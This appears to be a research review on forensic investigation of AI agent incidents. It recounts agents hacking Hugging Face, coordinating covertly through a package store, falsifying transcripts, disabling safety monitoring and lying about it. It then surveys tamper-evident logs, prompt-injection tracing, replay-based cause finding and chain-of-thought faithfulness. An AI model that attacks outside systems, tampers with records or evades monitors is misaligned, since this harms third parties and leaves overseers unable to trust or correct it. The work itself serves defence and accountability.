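Hugging Face's total includes 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, before the agents had entered its production systems. These must have come from records of the agents' activity elsewhere, so the total covers more than requests to Hugging Face's servers. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, so the total does not measure damage.

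The accounts differ on when agents took over a third party's rented computing environment, which they later used to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 on 9 July, but according to Dubach, Hugging Face recovered a command from 04:01. The earlier time is plausible because, according to OpenAI's own timeline, at 03:32 an agent posted full instructions for entering the environment. The timeline's "first confirmed" entries don't rule out earlier activity, so OpenAI may have missed the first few hours.

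The two accounts also differ on how many credentials the agents found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. The transcripts should show which figure is correct, but only OpenAI can now check them.

### Who set the limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period under review. It says the period starts on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and ends on 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, beginning on 7 July, and nearly all of the transcripts date from that day or later.

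These dates suit a study of the attack but exclude much of what might explain it. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity, and so could not run experiments that removed one factor at a time. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not, for instance, rerun the same agents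 without a message board to see whether any would still attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI reports that, in a related experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and surrounding program from its public products. It calls this result preliminary and does not say which models it tested, so the result may not apply to the agents in this attack.

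The same reader called it unacceptable to have the transcripts analysed by a model that had taken part, since the method would fail if models really were conspiring. Wijk and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They list their use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a serious limitation, but argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. On access, they point out that OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied the broader data their first drafts had lacked.

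They also disclose that they took no payment apart from the computing credits, but that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, so they paraphrased the rest. They say that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

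OpenAI's report gives readers even less to check. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, criticizes the report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's conclusions about the agents' motives with the words it based them on.

An evaluator that runs the test itself does not have to negotiate for transcripts. In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used its own records to count 19 instances of the behaviour in question in 122 attempts, or about one for every six. Wijk and colleagues could not publish a comparable rate because OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had launched. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, which would be about 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents but only 1.5% if it launched 80,000.

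## Logs that reveal tampering and missing entries

Much of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from transcripts stored by OpenAI's systems, which some agents had learned to falsify. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record multi-agent systems. It assumes that the suspects write the evidence, that an agent may act with a later investigation in mind, and that an attacker may control part of the logging software. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said that one of the agents had falsely denied it.

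An investigator who receives a log needs to know whether anyone has changed it (its integrity) and whether anything is missing from it (its completeness). Existing methods protect integrity well, but completeness is much harder to protect.

### A hash chain with four entries

Most tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, also called digests. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Suppose the financial adviser's log has four entries:

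1. A client asks about savings products.
2. The assistant reads a document.
3. The policy check allows a transfer.
4. The assistant makes the transfer.

If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the digests are

$$d_1=H(e_1),\quad d_2=H(e_2,d_1),\quad d_3=H(e_3,d_2),\quad d_4=H(e_4,d_3)$$

If someone edits entry 2 to name a different document, the entry's digest no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Correcting that copy changes the digest of entry 3, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 4. The editor therefore has to recalculate every later link to make the log consistent again.

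A person who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute the digests in a fraction of a second. The new chain is valid but ends in a different digest, so the edit can be detected only if someone else kept the original final digest, $d_4$. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in *aiAuthZ*, which describes a system that keeps such a chain.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that a transfer followed. If the software never recorded the transfer, the chain also has no broken link to reveal the omission.

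In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed both changes to the last event. Only the last event has this weakness, but it may matter most, because someone who has just done something wrong will want to remove the newest entry.

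### Sequence numbers and published digests

If a log goes from entry 2 to entry 4, an examiner knows that entry 3 is missing. Under HANSARD, separate recorders would number everything that passes through each channel, such as tool calls, so a dropped entry would show up as soon as the next one arrived. The numbers have to come from something the suspect doesn't control, since a dishonest program could leave out an event and give its number to the next one. Numbering also doesn't reveal entries missing from the end, because a log cut off after entry 3 has no gap.

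Published digests can reveal that entries are missing from the end of a log. If the firm publishes $d_4$ at noon, nobody can later pass off a log that ends at entry 3 as the complete record up to noon. HANSARD's recorders would continuously publish digests in a public log that anyone can check and that only grows. Logs of this kind already exist for websites' security certificates, and Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe them in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

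Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one digest on a blockchain for every 100 events. Their software combines the events' digests in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an examiner check one event with seven other digests, without seeing the remaining 99 events.

Publishing a log's digests also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows one to the police and the other to an insurer. Each version is a valid chain, so checking one alone doesn't reveal that the other exists. In ten tests, the recorder always detected this with published digests and never without them. The result follows from the mathematics, so these few tests mainly confirm that the program works.

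An attacker can still change whatever the recorder has not yet published. At one event per second, publishing every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of records open to tampering. This costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network. Publishing every ten events cuts the exposure to ten seconds and raises the cost to about $23. On Ethereum's main network, either option would cost 3,000 times as much.

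### False entries in a valid log

Even an intact hash chain can't show that its entries were true when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the program around the model leave out a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

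Logs can be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs lacked calls that the model had made. The missing calls never ran, but their absence would have misled an investigator who wanted to know what the model had tried to do.

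Dai and colleagues also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Their solution is a second record, kept by a separate process that logs every exchange with the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. Software then looks for events that appear in only one of the two records.

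Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison in advance. It detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. A model that knew the rules found one gap and exploited it 35 times. After the researchers closed the gap, all 50 of the model's further attempts failed.

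Several things can remain undetectable even with sequence numbers, published digests and a second record:

- **Actions outside the recorded channels.** Kodathala tested two agent programs whose built-in tools remained switched on beside a gateway that was supposed to check every call. The model used the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway.
- **False entries from a recorder that an attacker already controls.** Published digests protect the entries from before the attack, but give no reason to trust later ones.
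- **Details that neither record contains.** Dai and colleagues' second record included whether the last command of a run had succeeded, but not its full output, so someone could alter that output unnoticed.
- **Two records that contain the same lie.** If one company controls both, it can make them agree. Sardianos and colleagues concede that a dishonest recorder can't be defeated within one organisation, and rely on other organisations' records to expose the inconsistency.

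Dai and colleagues made the recorder each run's only route to the outside, which reduced the risk of unrecorded channels. No other connection succeeded in the 84 runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated, so an investigator would want evidence that the isolation had worked.

### HANSARD's five recording points

HANSARD would record a system at five points that an agent should be unable to avoid if it is to do anything:

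1. **Model use.** A record of each request could preserve the assembled context window.
2. **Tool calls.** These include commands, web requests and transactions.
3. **Messages between agents.** The recorder would save every message whether or not it could interpret the content.
4. **Memory writes.** An agent may save text from an untrusted web page and later treat it as established fact. HANSARD would raise an alarm if the agent saved such text without a recorded check.
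5. **Delegation.** This is where one agent gives another a task or the authority to act.

The recorders would be ordinary programs, so they could not take instructions from text that might manipulate a model. Each would sign its entries with a key kept in a protected part of a chip that other software on the computer should be unable to read.

The categories might be less clear in a real incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used tool calls to exchange messages through a store of software packages. HANSARD might have recorded these exchanges at the second point, but investigators would still have had to recognise them as messages, and some of the messages as assignments.

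### Turning the log into a graph

HANSARD would link its entries in a provenance graph, which shows how each result came about. The graph would be compatible with *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from W3C, the organisation that sets technical standards for the web. PROV has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that uses or produces data, and an agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity.

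In the adviser case, the transaction order would be an entity that a tool call generated. The tool call would be an activity associated with the assistant, and the relation "acted on behalf of" would link the assistant to the advisory firm. An investigator could follow these links back from the order to the corrupted document and to the firm.

A link from the document to the order would show that the assistant had received the document, but not that the document had changed its behaviour. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV also has no direct way to record that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because this depends on the content of the evidence. HANSARD adds its own types of link and proposes testing causes separately by replay.

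It makes two other sensible choices. The recorder labels each piece of text with its source, and the agent can't change the label. The agent's explanation of its own behaviour goes into the graph without any causal links, because such explanations are unreliable.

### Evidence grades and a promise made in advance

Every finding under HANSARD would receive one of four grades, which limits what an investigator may conclude from it.

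| Grade | Evidence | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the log | A hypothesis to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that nothing on its channels was changed or omitted | What the log contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that support a cause, with the uncertainty stated | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in separate organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

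Sardianos and colleagues expect most evidence to be E1, and warn that using it to name someone would lead to confident mistakes. The warning is reasonable for findings that rest on a log alone, but the scale leaves out other kinds of evidence. There is no known sealed record of the attack on Hugging Face, so every finding about it would be E0, or "not evidence" on the scale. This would include the finding that OpenAI's agents were responsible, even though OpenAI has admitted it and Hugging Face's separate records support it.

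The scale also requires proof of a cause before anyone can name a responsible party. But on the German wiki, it became clear whose agents had written the posts while it was still uncertain why they had behaved that way.

HANSARD's most practical idea may be the readiness profile, a signed statement the operator publishes before the system starts work. It lists which channels the system will record, which known channels it will not, what it will save for replays, how long it will keep records, and what it will share with other organisations. The profile therefore sets the highest grade a later finding can reach.

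Suppose the advisory firm can't produce a history of changes to its document store. If its profile promised one, the firm has lost evidence or is withholding it. If the profile said that the firm would not record these changes, the missing history is not a sign of a cover-up, though it may be a sign of poor preparation. Operators write their own profiles, so a firm that promises very little can keep its promise and still leave investigators with almost nothing, unless a regulator or its customers demand more.

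### Systems that people have built

Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD "an architecture, not a system", and nobody is known to have implemented it. They leave open whether a busy service could handle the overhead of recording all five points.

Parts of it exist in other systems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, which intercepts tool calls, checks them against the operator's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, along with 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

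| | HANSARD | Aegis | Agent Flight Recorder | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Design | Tested system | Prototype | Tested system |
| Main records | All five points | Tool calls, rule checks and approvals | Tool calls, approvals, effects and delegation | Prompts, responses, tool calls and data |
| Would later edits show? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No protection described |
| Would a missing event show? | Yes, on recorded channels | Not tested | Not if the recorder never received it | No protection described |

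*PROV-AGENT* is the closest to HANSARD's graph, since it extends the same standard. It can trace a faulty decision back to its source and forward to the results it affected. Its published account describes no protection against tampering and doesn't report how much time or storage the system uses.

Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels of integrity, because outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. Dai and colleagues' experiment suggests a limit to what those checks establish. A signature can prove which program wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but an investigator who suspects that program still needs a second source. Aegis can partly serve as that source because it sits between the model and its tools, though it can record only the calls that reach it.

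### Time and storage

The measured delays are small. The Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than a plain log, which took 20. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 as added time. Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, including the rule check, which is less than 1% of the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

Ratios and percentages can make these logs seem much slower than they are in practice. Recording an event with *AuditWeave* (2026) took 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list, but the program still handled about 44,600 events a second. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports that its checks and recording added 65.9% to the time for a minimal task but only 4.4% for a large batch. Sealing the record took 0.8 milliseconds.

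Storage is a bigger concern. The Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at that rate, a run with 1,000 events would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day half a terabyte.

These figures leave out most of the text an investigator would want to read. If an agent sends 100,000 tokens to the model at each of 1,000 steps, saving every prompt in full would take about 400 megabytes, assuming four bytes per token, or nearly 800 times the half-megabyte estimate. Most of each prompt repeats the previous one, so a recorder could save only the changes, as long as it also noted when the program shortened or replaced earlier text. Dai and colleagues' second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked. Without repeated copies of the same files, it would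 have taken up 1.08 times as much.

### Privacy and deletion

The full text is also the most sensitive part of the record. The adviser's log would include details of clients' savings, debts and family circumstances, and a log designed to resist deletion could keep those details indefinitely.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with a separate key and store that content outside the chain. An auditor who needs three events out of 1,000 receives only three keys. This works if the operator and auditor cooperate. But the keys in each batch derive from a master key, so a court that obtained the master key could read the whole batch.

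An operator can erase an event by destroying its encrypted content and leaving its digest in the chain. In Kodathala's system, which works this way, the chain still passes its check, and an investigator can see that an entry existed but not what it contained. The Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, so the operator has to destroy both keys, after re-encrypting any other events it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would satisfy EU data protection law. Compliance may also depend on whether the remaining information could identify someone.

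Anyone can recover a short value, such as an account number, from its digest by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. Adding secret random characters to the value before hashing prevents this.

### When records expire or belong to different companies

An AI provider's copy can be an excellent second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them exactly matched the researchers' own record. But providers may not keep these copies for long. Under Anthropic's 2025 default retention period of 30 days, for example, the earliest conversations in the adviser case could have been deleted before anyone noticed the fraud.

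HANSARD would keep digests for years and content for a shorter time. Digests take up little space and reveal little about the content, but they can only verify a copy that somebody still has. Sardianos and colleagues consider the six-month legal minimum for some systems short, given how long intrusions can go unnoticed.

The rest of the evidence may be spread across several companies. The provider has the model's inputs and outputs, the operator has the instructions and approvals, and an outside service has its own record of what the agent requested. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, tells customers to preserve their request and response identifiers, tool calls and application records if OpenAI has stopped their agents. The identifiers can connect a customer's log entry to the provider's record of the same request.

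HANSARD would have each company publish digests continuously and release the content only under legal process. A company could then prove that its log was genuine without publishing its model or its customers' data. The Agent Flight Recorder connects two logs more directly. When one company's agent gives a task to another's, the second log includes the digest of the entry in the first. If the first company later changed that entry, it would no longer match the digest. Both companies would need compatible recorders, but Sardianos and colleagues say the common protocols for connecting agents and tools have no standard audit record. Aegis records which agent made a call, but not the full chain of requests behind it.

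If the logs are lost, an examiner may still be able to recover part of the chain from a watermark. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each agent its own hidden signal, so that an examiner can tell which agent wrote each part of a joint document. In the main tests, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored between 21% and 25% at identifying agents, while other methods scored at most about 4%.

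## Finding the cause of a false AI research report

Even an unaltered log shows only what an AI system received and what it did next, not whether the first caused the second. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) works through an incident in which an analyst has to find the source of a false statement.

GPT-Researcher is an open-source program that gathers information and uses a language model to plan and write a report. In the incident, a user asked it "Is Nvidia stock price going up?" and received a report with false information, although its reports on other subjects were correct. The program had used web pages and the user's knowledge base, a collection of stored documents. The analyst received the report, the user's description, the program's log and its source code.

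The false report had three likely explanations: the model made the information up, somebody altered one of the web pages, or somebody put a false document in the knowledge base. Any of these could have produced a single false report among correct ones.

The log recorded the question, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the fact that the program had sent requests to OpenAI's service. Cai and colleagues say this was enough to rule out model error and altered pages, but they don't explain how. These entries don't show what the pages contained that day or what the model received. Saved copies of the pages and prompts would have been much better evidence, because the analyst could have searched them for the false statement.

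### From 1,895 function calls to one

After settling on the knowledge base, the analyst looked for the entry point, the function call that first brought the false content into the program. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have done so. The analyst matched messages in the log with the lines of code that print them to eliminate calls on irrelevant paths, but 1,518 remained. Checking one call could mean tracing a variable through several parts of the program, so checking them all would have taken hours.

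Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It works in four steps:

1. The program's developers label the functions that exchange data with the outside world or with internal stores such as a knowledge base. For GPT-Researcher, they had to label 41 of 607 functions.
2. Origin traces where the data returned by each call could travel through the code. Programmers call this taint analysis.
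3. Using the labels and a set of rules, Origin sorts the functions into groups, such as those that retrieve stored information and those that assemble prompts.
4. The analyst asks whether data can flow from one group to another, picks a likely start and end point from the results, and asks for the paths between them.

The analyst asked how stored information could reach a prompt and then the program's output, and Origin returned 135 functions. The end point was easy to find because the false information was in a PDF and one function's name described writing PDFs. Three functions loaded documents, one each from the local disk, a cloud service and the program's memory. The user had said that the knowledge base was on the local disk, which ruled out the other two. Origin then found four paths from the local-disk function to the PDF, including the one the false information had taken.

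From this, the developers can identify the line of code that loaded the false document, but not the document itself. The same line loads every local file, and the log didn't record file names. Cai and colleagues recommend recording the call's inputs at that line, which would help only with future incidents. The user would still have to search a knowledge base that might contain hundreds of documents.

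### How well Origin worked

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attacks against five open-source programs. An analyst using it found the correct entry point every time, with two queries in five cases and four in the other three. Some of the attacks had two stages. In one, an attacker's chat message entered a program's memory and misled the program in a later conversation with somebody else. The analyst had to trace the false answer to the memory, and then to the attacker's message.

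Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Cai and colleagues also knew the right answers, and their only experiment with outside participants tested the labelling, not the investigations. Origin put many functions in the wrong group. About 20% of its assignments for GPT-Researcher were wrong, and an entry point in a misgrouped function could be hard to find.

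Still, existing tools did much worse. Cai and colleagues gave three of them the correct entry point, so the tools only had to confirm the path. Two failed on all eight attacks, and the third partly confirmed the path for one.

Origin took between 6 and 111 seconds to analyse a program, and its queries took less than a tenth of a second on average. The labelling takes people longer, but a language model can draft the labels for them to check. Four participants worked 15% to 75% faster with these drafts and made fewer mistakes.

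Origin is designed for programs whose code fixes the order of the main steps. It can't generally trace an attack on an agent such as OpenClaw, where the model's output determines the next step. Its paths also show only that data could have travelled from the document to the report. The model might have made the same mistake without the document.

### Running the task again without the document

To test whether the document mattered, the analyst could replay the task with and without it, keeping everything else unchanged. Suppose the false statement appears in 17 of 20 runs with the document and 2 of 20 without it. Removing the document then lowers the error rate from 85% to 10%, or by 75 percentage points. With so few runs, the true fall could be from about 46 to 87 points, but this would still be strong evidence that the document mattered. The two errors without it would show that the model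 could also make the mistake on its own.

One run without the document would prove very little, since 3 of the 20 unchanged runs also avoided the error. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop, returned each to a random step, and let the agent repeat its original action and continue. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who had changed something at that step might have credited the change with these successes.

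In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. They asked 13 models to find the mistake and propose a single replacement action. Nine proposed a different email. Seven of these emails each led to success in all five reruns, compared with one in five when the agent sent its original email again. Another model changed the refund the agent had made one step before the email. None of the five reruns with that change succeeded, although three out of five had succeeded with the original refund.

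A successful repair shows that someone could still have prevented the harm at that step, but the harm may have begun elsewhere. Telling GPT-Researcher to check every figure against a second source might have kept the false information out of the report, but it would not have explained how that information got in.

A replay also has to reproduce the harm before it can test a cause. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one suitable case, from a simulated bank. They ran it twice unchanged and twice without the suspect input, and the harm occurred in none of the four runs. The experiment therefore provided no evidence for or against the suspect input as the cause.

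### Why two replays can differ

Replays can differ even when the random choice of tokens is turned off. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

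The answers differed because the number of other requests the computer was processing changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The software changed the order depending on how busy the computer was, and a tiny difference in the total could change which token was most likely. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, keeping the order constant increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change a model's answers.

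An investigator who can't control these details can run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. But this doesn't help if the provider has replaced the model. The GPT-Researcher log dates from September 2025, and a request to the same service a year later might reach a different version. The replay would then show only whether the false document misleads the new model. Sardianos and colleagues say that if a provider changes its model without notice, the investigator may have to give up on a causal finding.

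Missing tool results cause a similar problem. If nobody saved the web pages, a rerun will fetch today's versions, which may no longer contain what the program read. Even a complete record covers only the requests the program made. If GPT-Researcher is rerun without the false document, it might search for something new, and the record would contain no result for that search. The investigator would have to use a live result or invent one, and should report which.

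### Replays that agree with one another but not with the incident

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a less obvious problem with replays, which is that they can agree with one another but differ from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

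The saved states didn't include the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. All the copies restarted from the same wrong position, so they had the same failures as each other but not as the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original record, not just with other replays. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how often a missing position would change an agent's behaviour.

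That comparison should be as strict as the purpose of the replay requires. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded commands from 71 failed tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. After Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each command, 68 matched.

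Most of the original mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29, the rerun stopped matching because a login token had a different expiry time, and at least 24 of these still ended with the same database and test result. The other four produced the right output and test result but left different data in the database. An investigator who checked only the output would have accepted these four, and might have drawn a wrong conclusion if a later step depended on the data.

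### Finding the step that decided the outcome

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay to work out which of an agent's own steps mattered. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call that issued the refund only carried out a decision the agent had already made, although it looks like the obvious cause.

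Shah's software returns to one step, has the model choose again, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times for each step. Going back to an early step also makes the agent redo every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. The software therefore selects the last step at which choosing again still clearly reduces the harm.

This rule identifies only one step, but some harms need two. Shah tested this with an artificial three-step model in which harm occurred only if the first two steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each of those steps had a 30% chance of going wrong on a new attempt. Both went wrong in the recorded run, so harm was certain if neither changed. If the agent reran both steps, the chance of harm fell to $0.3^2=0.09$, a reduction of 0.91.

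If the agent repeated only the second step, the chance fell to 0.3, a reduction of 0.7. Adding the two reductions gives 1.61, which is far more than the total harm available to explain. Shah instead divides the 0.91 with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step contributes in every possible order. For the first step this is

$$\frac{(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)}{2}=0.455$$

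and the second step gets the same. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about zero for the third. The estimates added up to 0.909, very close to the correct total.

The result shows that the calculation works on a test with a built-in answer. Shah did not validate it on real incidents, where models may also have changed and records may be missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah gives no figure for how closely the replays match the original runs.

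Still, replay is a better basis for a causal finding than reading the transcript. Shah reports that, on one standard test, the best method that relied on a model's reading identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Counting cases can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of successful attacks in a collection of agent tests arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks used this route, so the figure gave no reason to think the route was more dangerous than others.

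### When no single agent seems to matter

Removing suspected causes one at a time can miss all of them. Suppose two research agents, A and B, each give the same false figure to a program that writes a report. If either agent is removed, the program still gets the figure from the other, so each test suggests that the removed agent made no difference. Two copies of a false document in GPT-Researcher's knowledge base could mislead an analyst in the same way.

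Sardianos and colleagues worry that somebody might arrange this on purpose, by dividing a harmful act among interchangeable agents so that none of them appears responsible. HANSARD therefore includes a measure that compares removing all the agents with removing each in turn:

$$\rho=\frac{v(\text{all})-\sum_a v(a)}{v(\text{all})}$$

Here $v$ is how much the chance of harm falls when an investigator removes the agents concerned. The table is for a case in which harm is certain if both agents are present and impossible if both are absent.

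| Situation | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(\text{all})$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either agent alone is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed, one after the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Real results would usually be less tidy. If the chance of harm is 90% with both agents, 70% with either alone and zero with neither, then $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are both 0.2, $v(\text{all})$ is 0.9, and $\rho$ is about 0.56. This suggests the agents mostly duplicated each other.

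A $\rho$ near zero is harder to interpret. Suppose a third agent, C, has to approve the figure before it goes into the report. Removing C prevents the harm, while removing A or B alone does nothing. The separate effects sum to 1, so $\rho$ is 0, just as it would be if C had acted alone, and the investigator could miss the duplication between A and B. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed cases or worked out what value should cause concern. A high value is not evidence of bad intent, because many operators use duplicate agents for reliability.

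HANSARD has a separate test for cases where one agent was only a backup. Suppose B did nothing in the incident but would have stepped in if A had failed. The investigator can remove A while keeping B inactive, as it was at the time. The harm then disappears, which shows that A was a cause. If both agents acted, the investigator has to remove both, because B's recorded action would still cause the harm with only A removed.

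Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face form almost 245,000, and each pair would need many replays. HANSARD would limit the search and require investigators to state the limit. If they found no cause within that limit, they could report that result but could not conclude that the agents were innocent.

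### Whether a finding matches the evidence

Investigators increasingly use AI to read logs, as researchers at METR and Redwood did after the attack on Hugging Face. Yun and colleagues tested whether two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, based their findings on the records they received. The 64 cases came from agents working in a simulated bank.

In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account named on it, citing "in-3" as its source for the transfer. The log showed that the account number had appeared in the bill, but the models received no table stating which record "in-3" referred to. The correct answer was therefore that the evidence didn't show which record the agent had cited. Sonnet guessed that it was the bill, and the complete records showed that the guess was right.

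Such a table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases. Without it, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 26 of them, and 22 of these claims happened to be right. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, of which 12 were right. An evaluation that checked only whether the answers were true would have given both models credit for the correct guesses. Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem either, because both made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases.

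With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. Sonnet still made unsupported claims in four cases, and Luna in five. A simple program that searched for the account number and looked up the citation in the table made no mistakes in all 64 cases.

Yun and colleagues ran both models with reasoning turned off, and more capable models are now available, so current AI investigators may do better. But no model can establish a link that is missing from the evidence, so whoever saves the log has to save the table with it. An investigator should use an ordinary lookup for this kind of question. Even then, a citation shows only which source the agent named, which may not be the source that influenced it.

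### What reasoning text can still show

An agent's reasoning text seems to offer a more direct answer, because it may include the reason for a choice. Researchers often test whether it includes the real reason by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the answer is C. They select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning text refers to the hint.

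*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. It also describes models that made a mistake in their reasoning and corrected it without showing the correction, so the written steps could not fully explain the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Only the answer mentioned it in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Overall, the hint appeared in the reasoning text in almost 88% of cases, but in the answer in only about a third. This is a good reason to save the full reasoning text where the provider releases it.

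These rates affect how much an investigator can infer from finding no mention of a suspect document. Suppose the investigator thinks it equally likely that the document did or did not influence the answer, and that the model never mentions an influence that wasn't there. If the model mentions real influences 25% of the time, finding no mention lowers the probability that the document influenced the answer from 50% to only about 43%. If the model mentions them 88% of the time, the probability falls to about 11%. The investigator would need the rate for the same model and similar evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that the rate also depends on how the influence reaches the model.

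Tests with simple hints may make reasoning text look less useful than it is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which a model had to work through clues before it could use them. The reasoning text in these tests almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clues. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* compares the text to a scratchpad that a model uses for complicated tasks. An attack with many steps is therefore more likely to leave useful reasoning than a single wrong word in a report.

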